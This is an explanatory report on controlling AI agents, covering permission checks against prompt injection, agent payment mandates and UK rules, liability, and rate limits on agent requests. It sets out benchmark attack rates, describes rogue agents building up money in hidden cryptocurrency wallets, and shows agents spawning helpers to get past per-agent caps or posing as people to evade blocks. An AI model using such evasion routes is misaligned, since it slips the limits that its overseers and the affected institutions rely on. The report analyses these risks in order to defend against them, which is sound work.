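*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every action against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. An AI model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent learns more. The model can remove permissions freely but needs approval to add any. CaMeL, described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), uses one model to plan from the user's request and another, which has no tools, to read untrusted text. Software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks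 it before every action.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) tests a gateway with a strict list of permitted payments. *SPA* (2026) makes the agent plan first and can then add strict rules on where data may go.

| System | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% to 1.0% | 79.4% to 76.3% |
| CaMeL | Nearly all stopped | 84% to 77% |
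| Combined limits (Muruaga) | 75–100% to 0%, for data theft | Down 8.6 or 13.9 points |
| *aiAuthZ* | 0% to 0% | 100% to 80% |
| *SPA*, adding strict data rules | At most 0.4% to 0% | 53.0% to 29.0% |

The task figures for Progent and CaMeL come from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026). The rows don't show which system is best, because the researchers used different models and settings.

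If a firm had to finish every lost task by hand, it could estimate the extra work from the last column. For 1,000 invoices, a loss of 3.1 points would give the clerk 31 more invoices, or about an hour and a half of work at three minutes each. A loss of 24 points, as in *SPA*, would add 12 hours.

The strictest rules prevent so many tasks from being completed because they often forbid an agent to use untrusted text in a sensitive action. *SPA* reports that about 53% of runs stopped at this check. Paying an invoice is one such action, since the amount comes from a document that someone else wrote. The building firm could avoid part of the problem by taking account numbers from its own supplier list and amounts from its orders. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a similar drop in task completion. Agents completed 62.5% of tasks under one policy and 33.2% under a stricter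 one, compared with 83.7% under a simpler defence that only limited which tools they could use.

In *aiAuthZ*, all the lost work came from one legitimate payment to a new payee. Sending such payments to a person for approval would recover some of it. Muruaga's results suggest how much this might help: task completion fell by 13.9 points when the system refused every action that needed approval, but by only 8.6 points when simulated people could approve those actions. Approvals can also be rare. In Progent, only 6% of rule updates needed one, and no attacks succeeded when people reviewed the rules.

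The gateway in *aiAuthZ* stopped no attacks because the two 2026 models it used had already resisted them all. This does not show that better models will soon make permission checks unnecessary, because the test covered only one kind of attack, with 20 cases for each setting. Muruaga cites a much larger test, with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, someone who tries 200 times can expect to succeed about once.

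Muruaga therefore inserted the harmful action directly, to test the permissions as if the model had already given in. Data theft fell to zero in all four areas. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and unwanted changes from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the actions that got through were of the same type as the user's own task, such as adding a calendar entry, so the rules that allowed the task also allowed them.

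These results also depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In another benchmark, Muruaga removed one pair from the list, and the success rate of data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. A firm would therefore need to review its list whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

### A lender's customer checks

Benchmarks can't show how these controls work in a company's daily operations. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Srinivasa, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that checked the identity of people applying for consumer credit in the US.

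The company first ran its agents on general service accounts that could do far more than any one case required. Nobody had abused the accounts, but access reviews found permissions that no job justified. In a regulated business, such permissions are a failure in themselves, because the company has to show that an agent could not have exceeded its role.

The redesigned system had five rules: every action had to carry a case number, agents could use only the tools their work required, they had to follow the current approved policy, personal data had to be removed before anything reached the model, and an auditor had to be able to reconstruct each decision. The old process took a median of two to three days. Under the new one, about four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to a person and took up to a week, so some applicants may have waited longer than before.

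Three problems remained or appeared along the way:

- The agents kept following an old policy while its replacement waited for approval, and put some customers through checks they no longer needed. Internal auditors noticed this, but the system's own monitoring did not.
- The tools had no place for a case number, so engineers had to change and retest every one.
- About one in nine applicants could not use the system at all, because it required both a working phone number and an email address.

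None of these was an attack, and tighter permissions would not have fixed them. The account covers one company, whose records are confidential, and it gives no count of attacks stopped. The faster decisions came from automating the work, so they are little evidence of the permissions' value. Srinivasa and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules don't catch an agent that uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose.

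### Checking contracts and law before each action

All of these systems enforce rules that a company wrote for its own agents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that such rules determine what an agent can access, but not whether it has legal authority to act or who is liable. In November 2026 they proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would check contracts and law at the moment an agent acts.

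A company would first register its agent and link it to the person or company legally responsible for it. The company would then attach contracts and other legal documents in a form that software can evaluate. When the agent tried to act, the system would consult these documents and the legislation, regulations and court decisions then in force.

Suppose the building firm's contract lets the firm withhold payment for damaged timber until the merchant replaces it. The agent has permission to pay the £1,200 invoice, but the delivery note records damage. An ordinary permission check would allow the payment, while a check of the contract could stop it and refer the matter to the director.

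Some clauses are much easier to check than others. Software can compare a payment date with a deadline, but it has to interpret language to decide whether a delay was "reasonable". The proposal covers both kinds of clause. An AI model that interprets a clause can make mistakes, and a court might later disagree with it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that some liability would remain under common law, and that the system has limits when it deals with people who haven't joined it.

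They list empirical validation as an open question, so there is no measured error rate to compare with the benchmark results. The building firm could already use the simplest part of the idea by having its gateway check each payment against the dates and amounts in the supplier's contract.

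## Letting an agent make payments

The building firm owns the gateway that limits its agent to one £1,200 payment. A shop or bank on the other side of a purchase can't see the gateway's rules, so it needs its own evidence that the customer agreed to pay. At present it usually gets this by asking the customer.

### Rules that expect a person

In the UK and the EU, many online payments require strong customer authentication. Customers have to confirm who they are with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a face. The bank also has to tie the approval to one amount and one payee, so that the approval becomes invalid if a fraudster changes either.

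An agent has no face to scan. It may be able to read the codes that a bank sends to a phone, but passing that check doesn't show that the customer was there. Tying the approval to an amount is an even bigger obstacle. Someone who tells an agent to buy concert tickets when they go on sale can't approve the price in advance, because they don't know it yet.

*The Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, found that the UK's payments rules as a whole assume a human approves payments. Even open banking, which lets other companies start payments from a customer's bank account, relies on the customer clicking "approve". Customers can limit or withdraw that consent, but Mills thinks this form of consent can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks.

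Subscriptions already let a business collect monthly payments after the customer authenticates once. But the customer has chosen that business and knows what it supplies, whereas an agent may have to choose both the business and what to buy.

When an agent makes a purchase, somebody has to prove who the customer is, what they asked for, what limits they set, and that the purchase falls within those limits. A login proves only who the customer is. The usual proposal for proving the rest is a mandate, a verifiable record of what the customer has told the agent to buy or pay, and within what limits.

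### Buying two concert tickets

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and by what means, and goes to the companies that handle the money. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with a wider shopping protocol, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

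If the customer is present, they approve the finished basket, much as they do now. If they are away, each mandate starts as an "open" one that contains their conditions, and the agent later adds a "closed" one for a particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they are available, for no more than $1,000. With a budget of £200 and some invented details, the purchase would go like this:

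1. The agent turns the instruction into two open mandates. One allows two tickets for Saturday's concert in blocks A to C, and the other allows up to £200 from the customer's debit card.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary software, outside the AI model's control, shows the customer both mandates. The customer approves them with a face scan, and the software signs them with the customer's key. The mandates name this agent's key, so another agent can't use them, and they expire on Friday night.
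3. On Friday morning, with the customer at work, the agent puts two £95 tickets in a basket. The seller signs a description of the basket, including the £190 price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this basket. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the seller's signed description, which would no longer match if anyone altered the basket.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which holds the customer's card details. The provider checks the signatures, confirms that £190 is within the budget, and issues a payment token for this purchase.
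6. The agent sends the seller this token and the checkout mandates. The seller checks that the basket is unchanged and meets the customer's conditions.
7. The seller's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket and requests the money, and the customer's bank approves the payment.
8. The processor and the seller issue signed receipts. The £190 then reaches the seller through the card network's ordinary settlement.

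The specification requires ordinary, predictable code for all these checks, even where a company also uses an AI model. The agent therefore can't persuade the credential provider to accept £240. The seller also doesn't need to see the customer's budget, so it can't raise the price to £200 on learning that the customer would pay that much. This protection is weaker if the seller processes its own payments, which AP2 allows.

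The first step, in which the agent interprets the customer's request, is the least certain. The customer asked for seats near the stage, and the agent decided that this meant blocks A to C. If part of block C is behind a pillar, the mandate will still prove that the customer agreed to sit there. Under AP2, the agent repeats back what it thinks the customer wants, and a seller who finds a request too vague can require the customer to come back and confirm it. But customers may skim the confirmation screen, especially if they see one every day.

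AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign the mandates with its own key instead of the customer's. Customers then don't need their own keys, but in a dispute, the evidence of what the customer approved would come from the company whose agent may have made the mistake.

An agent could also spend £400 on tickets with a £200 mandate by using it on two websites at once. The specification forbids an agent from presenting a mandate again unless the first attempt failed, but a faulty agent might do so anyway. The credential provider sees each payment request, so it should keep its own record of used mandates. AP2 doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent.

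### Approved agents and standing instructions

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol starts by verifying the agent instead of the purchase. Visa vets each agent and gives it a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against Visa's directory of approved agents. The signatures expire, so a thief can't save one and use it later, as Finextra's *The role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* explains.

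Visa's protocol builds on Web Bot Auth and fills a gap in it. A fraudster can publish a key but can't add it to Visa's directory. A genuine signature still doesn't prove that the customer wanted these tickets, since an approved agent can misunderstand an instruction. A shop could use both systems, checking the agent's signature when the agent arrives and its mandate when it pays. Visa intends its protocol to work alongside others.

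techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan and the Mansion House agenda 2026* reports that Mastercard is also piloting agent payments and chose the UK for the first European launch of its tools. Mills warns that the identity systems emerging for agents don't work with one another, and that each scheme or platform sets its own rules on liability and withdrawing permission. A customer whose agent shops through two schemes might have to cancel its access in each one.

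Bank payments can avoid the card networks. With a Direct Debit, the customer authorises a business to collect an agreed amount on an agreed schedule, and can cancel at any time. GoCardless, which processes these payments, argues in *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (GoCardless, 2026) that they suit agents better than card payments do. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sensible for regular bills, because one approval can cover years of payments.

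Variable recurring payments allow more flexible amounts and timing. In its consultation *Modernising payment services regulation*, the UK Treasury plans to give payment companies a new right to lodge a customer's mandate for a series of payments with the customer's bank. These mandates are simpler than AP2's because they cover only the payments, not what each one buys.

| Arrangement | What it can show | What it leaves open |
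|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates | The purchase meets conditions that the customer approved | Whether the agent wrote down the right conditions |
| Visa's signed requests | Visa has approved this agent | Whether the customer wanted this purchase |
| Direct Debit | The customer agreed to let this business collect | Whether an agent chose the right business or plan |
| Variable recurring payments | The customer agreed to a series of payments | Whether each purchase is what the customer asked for |

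### The UK's plans

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. One in five UK adults were open to AI making decisions for them. For payments, Mills thinks a firm will have to establish whether an agent acted within authority that was valid, current and properly limited. The UK has no standard way to record this authority across financial services, and no registry of the companies that operate agents.

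Mills recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a framework for agents' mandates, identity and liability, and sets out four routes:

- a protocol that firms must follow when they build agents
- standards within Open Finance, the planned extension of open banking to products such as savings and insurance
- principles agreed with other countries' regulators
- a protocol for the whole UK economy

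Mills prefers Open Finance because it would cover more than payments, but accepts that agents may spread faster than Open Finance matures. The first two routes could also run in parallel. For a bank that needs to decide next year, a narrow payments protocol would probably be more useful than a broad standard that arrives later.

Eight days after the review, the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) called for standards on liability and disputes, agent identification, and authentication between machines. The government's AI Champions, who wrote the plan, want industry to write the standards first, with legislation where necessary. The government has accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *AI adoption plan financial services* (2026).

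In its consultation, the Treasury acknowledges that the UK's payment regulations predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents. It asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* reports that the government has already decided to revoke the statutory requirements for strong customer authentication so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. The requirements reduced fraud but made payments too burdensome for customers, according to A&O Shearman's *UK modernising payment services regulation*.

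This gives the FCA room to accept a signed mandate instead of an approval for each payment. But if those approvals prevented fraud, the mandate has to prevent at least as much, including fraud by people who trick a customer into signing a broad mandate.

Until new rules arrive, firms have the FCA's guidance of 24 November 2026, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. According to The Paypers, the guidance leaves firms to weigh the liabilities and decide whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls. Firms must also work out how customers will get help when something goes wrong. A company that supplies agents that provide payment services or financial advice may itself need FCA authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider.

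Banks may also face a legal risk if they refuse agents' payments. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and Freshfields (2026) asks whether this effectively obliges a bank to accommodate autonomous payments if its customers want them. A bank that refuses should record why, and whether a safer option, such as a low spending limit, would have met the customer's needs.

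Mills reports that 99.9% of adults in India have an Aadhaar digital ID, which the country's instant payment system, UPI, uses to identify customers and confirm transactions. UPI is now being connected to AI assistants at scale. These assistants can therefore rely on identity checks that almost every customer can complete, while the UK still has to agree on which digital identity to use. But Aadhaar only identifies the person, so India also needs a record of what that person told the agent to buy.

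### Live payments so far

The FCA's AI Live Testing programme lets firms try out AI products in real use under the regulator's oversight. GoCardless joined in April 2026 as the only payment provider in a group of eight firms. In September it went live with Trussell, a charity that runs a network of food banks. A donor can ask an agent how the charity would use the money and then set up a Direct Debit in the same chat. GoCardless describes the first such donation as the UK's first live account-to-account payment through an agent.

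The donor still confirms the payment in a GoCardless checkout inside the chat, so the test is weak evidence about agents that pay while the customer is away. A donation is also an easy case, because the charity can't send the donor the wrong goods. GoCardless says the test validated its view that bank payments suit agents, but it doesn't report the number of donations or the rates of fraud, disputes or errors. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. According to Legal 500, the FCA has other agent payment pilots in its testing programmes.

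Agent payment volumes are much larger in China. Mills reports that Alipay's system for agent payments handled 120 million transactions for 100 million users in one week of February 2026. Payment systems can evidently handle large numbers of agents, but the figure comes without an error rate, and the payments described as "agent-initiated" could include some that customers confirmed themselves.

If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong, a trial of unattended agents would need about 3,000 purchases to have a 95% chance of including even one mistake. The trial should count purchases that broke the mandate separately from those that met it but were not what the customer wanted. Better checking would reduce the first kind, but reducing the second requires agents that understand their customers better.

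### Who pays for the wrong tickets

Suppose the customer arrives at the concert and finds that a pillar blocks the view. Buying the wrong shoes would matter less, because UK consumers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days, whoever made the mistake. That right doesn't cover tickets for a fixed date.

A UK bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, considers the core issue to be when an agent's payment exceeds the authority that the payer gave it. The answer depends on where the mistake happened:

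- If the tickets cost £240, the customer has a strong case, because the mandate allowed only £200. The credential provider should have refused to issue a token, so the bank might then try to recover the money from it.
- If the tickets met every condition, the seller and the bank did what the customer had approved. The customer probably has to bear the loss.
- If the customer said "near the stage" and the agent wrote "any block", the mandate supports the seller, but the original chat supports the customer. The customer's best claim may be against the company that supplied the agent, if its terms allow one.

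AP2 explains how to combine the mandates and receipts into evidence of what the customer and each company saw. It does not cover dispute resolution or how long anyone must keep the evidence. The records can therefore show which check failed, but they don't determine who has to pay. They may also omit the chat, which is the most important evidence in the third case.

Consumers also disagree about who should put right an agent's payment mistake, such as a wrong amount or payee. In a YouGov survey that GoCardless commissioned, 44% thought the company providing the agent should. GoCardless wants regulators, banks, businesses and AI companies to negotiate a shared set of rules. Merchants are waiting to be told what to prepare for, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

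Uncertainty about liability can remove the benefit of using an agent. Mills expects a firm that can't tell who will bear a loss to ask the customer to confirm each step. This caution makes sense for a bank. If it earns 0.2% on a £190 purchase, or 38p, one refund that it can't recover cancels its income from 500 such purchases.

A reasonable split would make each party pay for the mistakes it could most easily have prevented. Companies that fail to check a mandate would cover purchases outside it. The agent's supplier would cover losses from instructions the agent wrote down wrongly, at least where the customer couldn't reasonably have noticed. Customers would pay for choices they clearly approved. Banks, sellers and suppliers could put much of this into contracts now, but a customer who uses a free agent from a small foreign company might still have no practical way to recover a loss.

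### Keeping money from rogue agents

Mandates protect customers from agents that overspend, but they don't stop an agent from building up money of its own. Hadfield and colleagues point out that new payment protocols mostly standardise how agents carry out transactions and do not address this problem. Criminals could tell agents to accumulate as much financial power as possible, perhaps too quickly for regulators to oversee, and rogue agents might eventually do the same for their own benefit.

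Besides account freezes, Hadfield and colleagues discuss compliance checks before an agent may transact and limits on the kinds of transactions it can make. A cap on an agent's holdings, like a cap on requests, would have to cover all of one principal's accounts, so banks would need to share information about who that principal is.

The main objection to strict limits is still that they could push agents into cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues describe how a rogue agent could earn money in the informal economy and keep it in hidden wallets.

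How much this weakens the proposal depends on what an agent can buy with cryptocurrency. If the company renting out computing power accepts only pounds, the agent has to exchange its cryptocurrency first, and an exchange that checks its customers could stop it. As more sellers accept cryptocurrency directly, agents will need exchanges less often. Payment companies are already making this easier. AP2 includes sample code for paying through a protocol called x402, and Visa is working with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase to make its own protocol compatible with x402.

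The UK government proposes to bring payments in some stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, under the same regulated activities as ordinary payments. Firms would need the FCA's permission to offer them, which would give regulators a way to require checks on agents that use those firms. These checks still wouldn't cover transfers between two private wallets. Restrictions therefore couldn't stop a rogue agent from earning money, but they could make spending it slower and more expensive, especially if banks refuse payments from wallets whose owners they can't identify.

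## Limiting how many requests agents can make

A spending limit doesn't restrict requests that are free to send, such as the invoice agent's queries to suppliers or a flood of letters to a council. The usual defence is a rate limit, and whoever sets one has to decide what to count and whom to count it against.

### What to count, and against whom

Requests are the easiest thing to count, because software can do it without reading them. But a two-line question and a 200-page complaint each count as one request. An organisation can instead limit pages, the money at risk or the hours of staff time that requests take. Hours matter most to an overloaded office, but someone has to estimate them before doing the work.

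Australia's freedom of information law lets government bodies refuse requests that would take too much work to process. Mondaq's *When Is An FOI Processing Estimate Reasonable?* describes a 2026 case in which the foreign ministry refused a request for documents about a sanctions decision because answering it would take an estimated 113.75 hours. The Information Commissioner accepted the estimate, which covered 1,152 pages and allowed about six minutes to examine and redact each one. But staff had to search for the documents and test a sample before they could produce the estimate, so an AI agent that sent many broad requests could keep an office busy just writing estimates.

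An organisation can limit requests per internet address, account, agent or principal. It can see addresses without requiring a login, but a whole office may share one address, and a sender can rent thousands. Accounts work better if they are hard to open. A limit per agent can contain one faulty copy. A limit per principal covers all of that principal's agents, but only if the organisation can identify the principal.

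### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Each sender has an imaginary bucket that holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a minute. A request uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the software refuses the request or makes it wait. After *t* minutes without a request, the bucket contains

min(b, tokens left + r × t).

The capacity *b* sets the largest burst, and the refill rate *r* sets the long-run pace. In any *t* minutes, a sender can make at most b + r × t requests.

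Suppose a council's planning website gives each account a bucket of 10 tokens that refills at one a minute. At 9.00 an agent asks for 15 records at once. The website provides 10 and refuses the other five. By 9.03 the bucket holds three tokens, so the agent can fetch three more. If it keeps asking, it can get 70 records in the first hour and 1,450 in the first day. A resident who opens four records and then reads them won't reach the limit.

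The token bucket has no hourly reset for an agent to exploit. A simpler rule that allowed 60 requests an hour and reset the count on the hour would let an agent send 60 at 9.59 and another 60 at 10.00.

Tokens can also represent pages or pounds. Suppose the building firm's bank had used a bucket of £20,000 that refilled at £80,000 an hour, roughly the rate at which the clerk pays out by hand. The agent that repeated last month's payments would have sent at most £260,000 by the noon check, instead of £800,000. But on an ordinary day, the same limit would make the agent take almost ten hours to pay £800,000 of genuine invoices, so the firm would lose most of the benefit of using the agent.

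### Two ways past a cap

The first way is to use false identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If a website allows 10 requests per identity, someone with 1,000 false identities can send 10,000. What the cap adds to the price of each request is

cost of one identity ÷ requests allowed per identity.

If a new identity costs £5, a cap of 10 requests per identity adds 50p to the cost of each request. Lowering the cap to one raises that to £5, but it also stops an honest person who needs to make two requests. If identities are free, a cap adds no cost, however low it is.

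The second way needs no deception. An agent with a large job may start five helpers, each of which starts five more, and so on for three levels:

5 + 25 + 125 = 155 helpers.

Suppose an agent creates five helpers, and each helper creates five more, down to a third level. With a cap of 10 requests per agent, the original and its helpers can send 1,560 requests between them without any agent breaking the rule. A fourth level would add another 625 helpers. The person who asked for the work may not know that any of the helpers exist.

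If all of a principal's agents share one request allowance, the principal can't get more requests by starting more agents. Alternatively, each agent can give its helpers part of its own allowance, which has the same effect. Neither method reduces demand if the requests come from many real people who each send only a few.

### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, noticed that some investigators were submitting unusually large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI. Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) limits each principal investigator to six applications a year. NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed.

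False identities pose little threat to NIH's cap of six applications a year, because an applicant normally needs the backing of a real university or company. But few applicants had come near the cap. NIH found that only 1.3% submitted more than six applications in 2024. At UC Davis, about two dozen investigators exceeded six in the 2025 financial year.

If only 13 of 1,000 applicants would exceed a cap of six applications each, and those 13 had each planned to send ten, the cap would remove 52 applications. If AI led just one in ten of the other applicants to write one extra application, that would add about 99.

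The cap also applies only to the people who lead an application. They can be co-investigators on any number of other applications, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*. A team that submits many applications can therefore sometimes put a different member in charge.

Applications have since reached record levels. NIH reviewed 33,640 for its May 2026 round. By September it had received more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, and the small-business deadlines had not yet passed, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026).

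The May 2026 round was between 4% and 17% larger than an average round in 2024, before the cap, though the 2024 average can only be estimated roughly. Jacobson (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, reports that NIH's main review centre handled 66,697 applications in 2024 and that it usually handles 77% of the total, which implies about 29,000 applications a round across NIH. But Jacobson also reports that the centre took on around 30,000 more applications a year when it absorbed the other review offices, which implies about 32,000 a round.

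Despite those figures, the cap may have had some effect, since there might have been even more applications without it. A 43-day government shutdown also disrupted the calendar, and NIH has been changing other application rules (listed in WashU's *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations*). Still, the cap did not keep the total down, and the 1.3% figure gave little reason to expect that it would.

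NIH has coped partly by spending less time on each application. Review panels now discuss 30–35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half. NIH made this change to clear the backlog from the shutdown and has kept it because it receives so many applications.

NIH has also consulted on limiting how many research grants one person can lead at once. Its *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports nearly 3,300 responses. People could still apply under such a rule, but anyone already at the limit would gain little from another application.

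### What other limits cost each side

A good limit places little burden on honest users and a heavy one on dishonest users. Suppose a successful claim is worth £200. A household that sends one claim with a 50% chance of success can expect to gain £100. A claims company that sends 10,000 weak claims, each with a 1% chance, can expect to gain £2 per claim.

A £5 fee would make the company's claims unprofitable, but the household would still have good reason to apply if it could spare £5. If the office instead took a £10 deposit and returned it after a successful claim, the household would still lose £5 on average, while the company would lose an average of £9.90 per claim. But the household would need twice as much money at the start, and it would lose the deposit as well as the £200 if the office wrongly rejected its claim.

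| Measure | What an honest user loses | What a dishonest bulk sender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per identity | Nothing, unless they need more than the cap allows | The cost of more identities |
| Fee | The fee, even if the claim is good | The fee on every claim |
| Deposit | The use of the money, and all of it if the claim fails | Most of the money, if most claims fail |
| Length limit | Time spent cutting, and perhaps an important detail | Very little, since an agent can shorten or split the text |
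| Structured form | Little in a simple case, more if the case doesn't fit the boxes | Little, once the agent can complete the form |
| Blocking agents by default | The agent's help | The effort of making the agent look like a person |

The last three depend mostly on effort, which agents make cheap. They can still help the office by making each request quicker to handle.

### Fees and rewards

Australia's government has proposed charging for information requests that don't concern the applicant's own personal data. IDM's *FOI System Costs Soar $A61 Million* reports an estimate by the Australia Institute, a think tank, that a A$50 fee would apply to 9,587 requests a year and raise A$479,350. The system costs A$86 million a year to run, or around A$4,100 for each of the about 21,000 requests decided in 2023–24. The fee would therefore cover little more than 1% of the average cost of a request,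 and it could save substantial money only by discouraging people from making requests.

The government has cited a wave of AI-generated requests, but the Australia Institute's figures point to a different cause, at least up to 2024. The number of requests decided had fallen from a peak of 34,000 in 2016–17, but each took an average of 51 hours, compared with 13 hours in 2006–07. Those figures end too early to rule out a later surge. Schmitz and colleagues describe the fee as something the government has considered, so demand before and after it can't be compared.

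The same bill would let agencies refuse requests likely to involve more than 40 hours of work. The current average is higher, though a few very large requests may be raising it. The Australia Institute objects that a slow agency could then withhold documents that an efficient one would have to release.

An organisation that pays for submissions can deter weak ones by ending payment. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 were real, down from more than 15% in earlier years. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

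In the following months, Stenberg said the project was getting fewer worthless reports and more good ones from people using AI. Better AI models may have caused much of that change, so it is only weak evidence that ending the reward worked. The project still had a heavy workload, and researchers who sent it good reports no longer got paid.

### Length limits and AI-written requests

Institutions also need to limit the length of each request. A typical complaint to a council has grown from about two pages to 20, according to the head of a body for council lawyers, quoted in Media Drum World's AI-assisted summary of a Guardian report. Some ombudsmen are introducing length limits in response.

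If staff need two minutes to read a page, limiting complaints to three pages cuts the reading time for a 20-page complaint from 40 minutes to six. An agent could undo that saving by splitting the complaint into seven parts, so the office also needs to cap the number of complaints each person can file. A three-page limit and a cap of ten complaints would restrict each person to 30 pages. The office should also let people add evidence later, since someone with a complicated medical history may not be able to fit it into three pages.

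In May 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published guidance that treats AI like any other technology for writing an information request. The ICO explains that authorities must respond to a request that meets the ordinary legal requirements, even if it cites cases that don't exist.

The guidance gives authorities several ways to limit the work. They can ask the person to clarify an unclear request, and they must help narrow one that would exceed the legal cost limit. They may consider refusing repeated requests for much the same information, or many related requests from a group running a campaign. The campaign rule helps against false identities because an authority can recognise 1,000 near-identical requests without working out who sent each one.

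The ICO also offers wording for authorities' websites that asks people to check that an AI-written request is short, accurate and limited to what they want to know. The check takes honest users almost no effort, but a dishonest sender can ignore it. Markson's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) reports that requests to central government had already reached record highs when the guidance appeared, so those figures are too early to show whether it has helped. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) quotes Scotland's information commissioner, who blames the unprecedented volume there on several factors.

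### Blocking by address or by default

Japanese authorities blocked certain internet addresses during a public consultation on the country's energy plan and dismissed some responses in batches. Schmitz and colleagues say that batch dismissal appears effective, but they don't report how many submissions the address block stopped or how many of those came from real people. Blocking one address could exclude a whole university, while a campaigner could move to another address. An office that blocks addresses should at least keep the blocked responses so that it can check a sample for ones from real residents.

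Cloudflare's new settings let website owners set separate rules for bots that index pages for search, bots that collect material to train AI, and agents that act for a person in real time. Owners can block each kind on every page, block it only on pages with advertisements, or allow it everywhere (Cloudflare, 2026). Since 15 September 2026, websites that newly join Cloudflare have by default blocked agents and training bots on pages with advertisements, but allowed search bots.

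This default is meant to protect advertising income. Lee and Becker reason that if a page carries advertisements, its owner wants human visitors. A public office's claim form usually carries no advertisements, so the default would leave it open to agents. The announcement included no estimate of how much agent traffic the change would stop.

How much blocking agents hurts honest users depends on the page. Someone whose agent can't read a newspaper article can open it themselves, but a blind person who relies on an agent to read websites may have no easy substitute. Cloudflare also blocks unverified bots, but only if it recognises them as bots.

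Lee and Becker acknowledge that a system based on trusted identities may not work for people who can't safely identify themselves. They suggest exploring private rate limiting, which generally means giving each visitor a fixed number of anonymous tokens. A website can then enforce a cap without learning who is visiting. Someone still has to stop one person from collecting 1,000 sets of tokens.

### Whom friction deters

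The usual defence of friction is that it deters people with weak claims but not people with strong ones. To test this, an office needs to know how many of the deterred claims were strong, not just whether it receives fewer claims.

Suppose an office receives 700 claims without a fee and approves 320. With a fee, it receives 400 and approves 200. The fee has removed 120 good claims along with 180 weak ones, but the success rate has risen from 46% to 50%, which makes the fee seem to screen out only weak claims.

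From 2013 to 2017, taking a claim to a hearing in Britain's employment tribunals could cost a worker up to £1,200 in fees, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). It noted that if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, the share of claims that succeeded should have risen, but it had been lower since the fees began.

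Requiring effort can also deter the people a program is meant to help. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied the closure of US government offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% but the number of recipients fell by 16%, so the people who dropped out were more likely to have qualified than other applicants. The effect was largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

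Some evidence also favours a little friction. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with a cash benefit in Indonesia. In some villages people had to apply, while in others officials automatically enrolled anyone who passed a test of their assets. Recipients were poorer in the villages that required applications, partly because better-off people didn't bother to apply. Making the application more inconvenient brought no further improvement.

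Agents weaken that favourable result, because it depends on better-off people finding the application too much trouble. If an agent does the work, they have no reason to stay away. People without a capable agent still face the full effort, and Schmitz and colleagues point out that the most capable agents are paid services. A longer form could therefore deter a poor applicant who fills it in by hand but not a richer one who uses an agent.

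Writing quality is also becoming less useful for identifying weak applications. Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to an analysis by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon reported in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Rees and Wilsdon say nobody can yet establish how much of this AI caused. They want funders to rely more on researchers' records and less on written proposals. This would reduce the advantage of polished text but could make it harder for newcomers to win a first grant.

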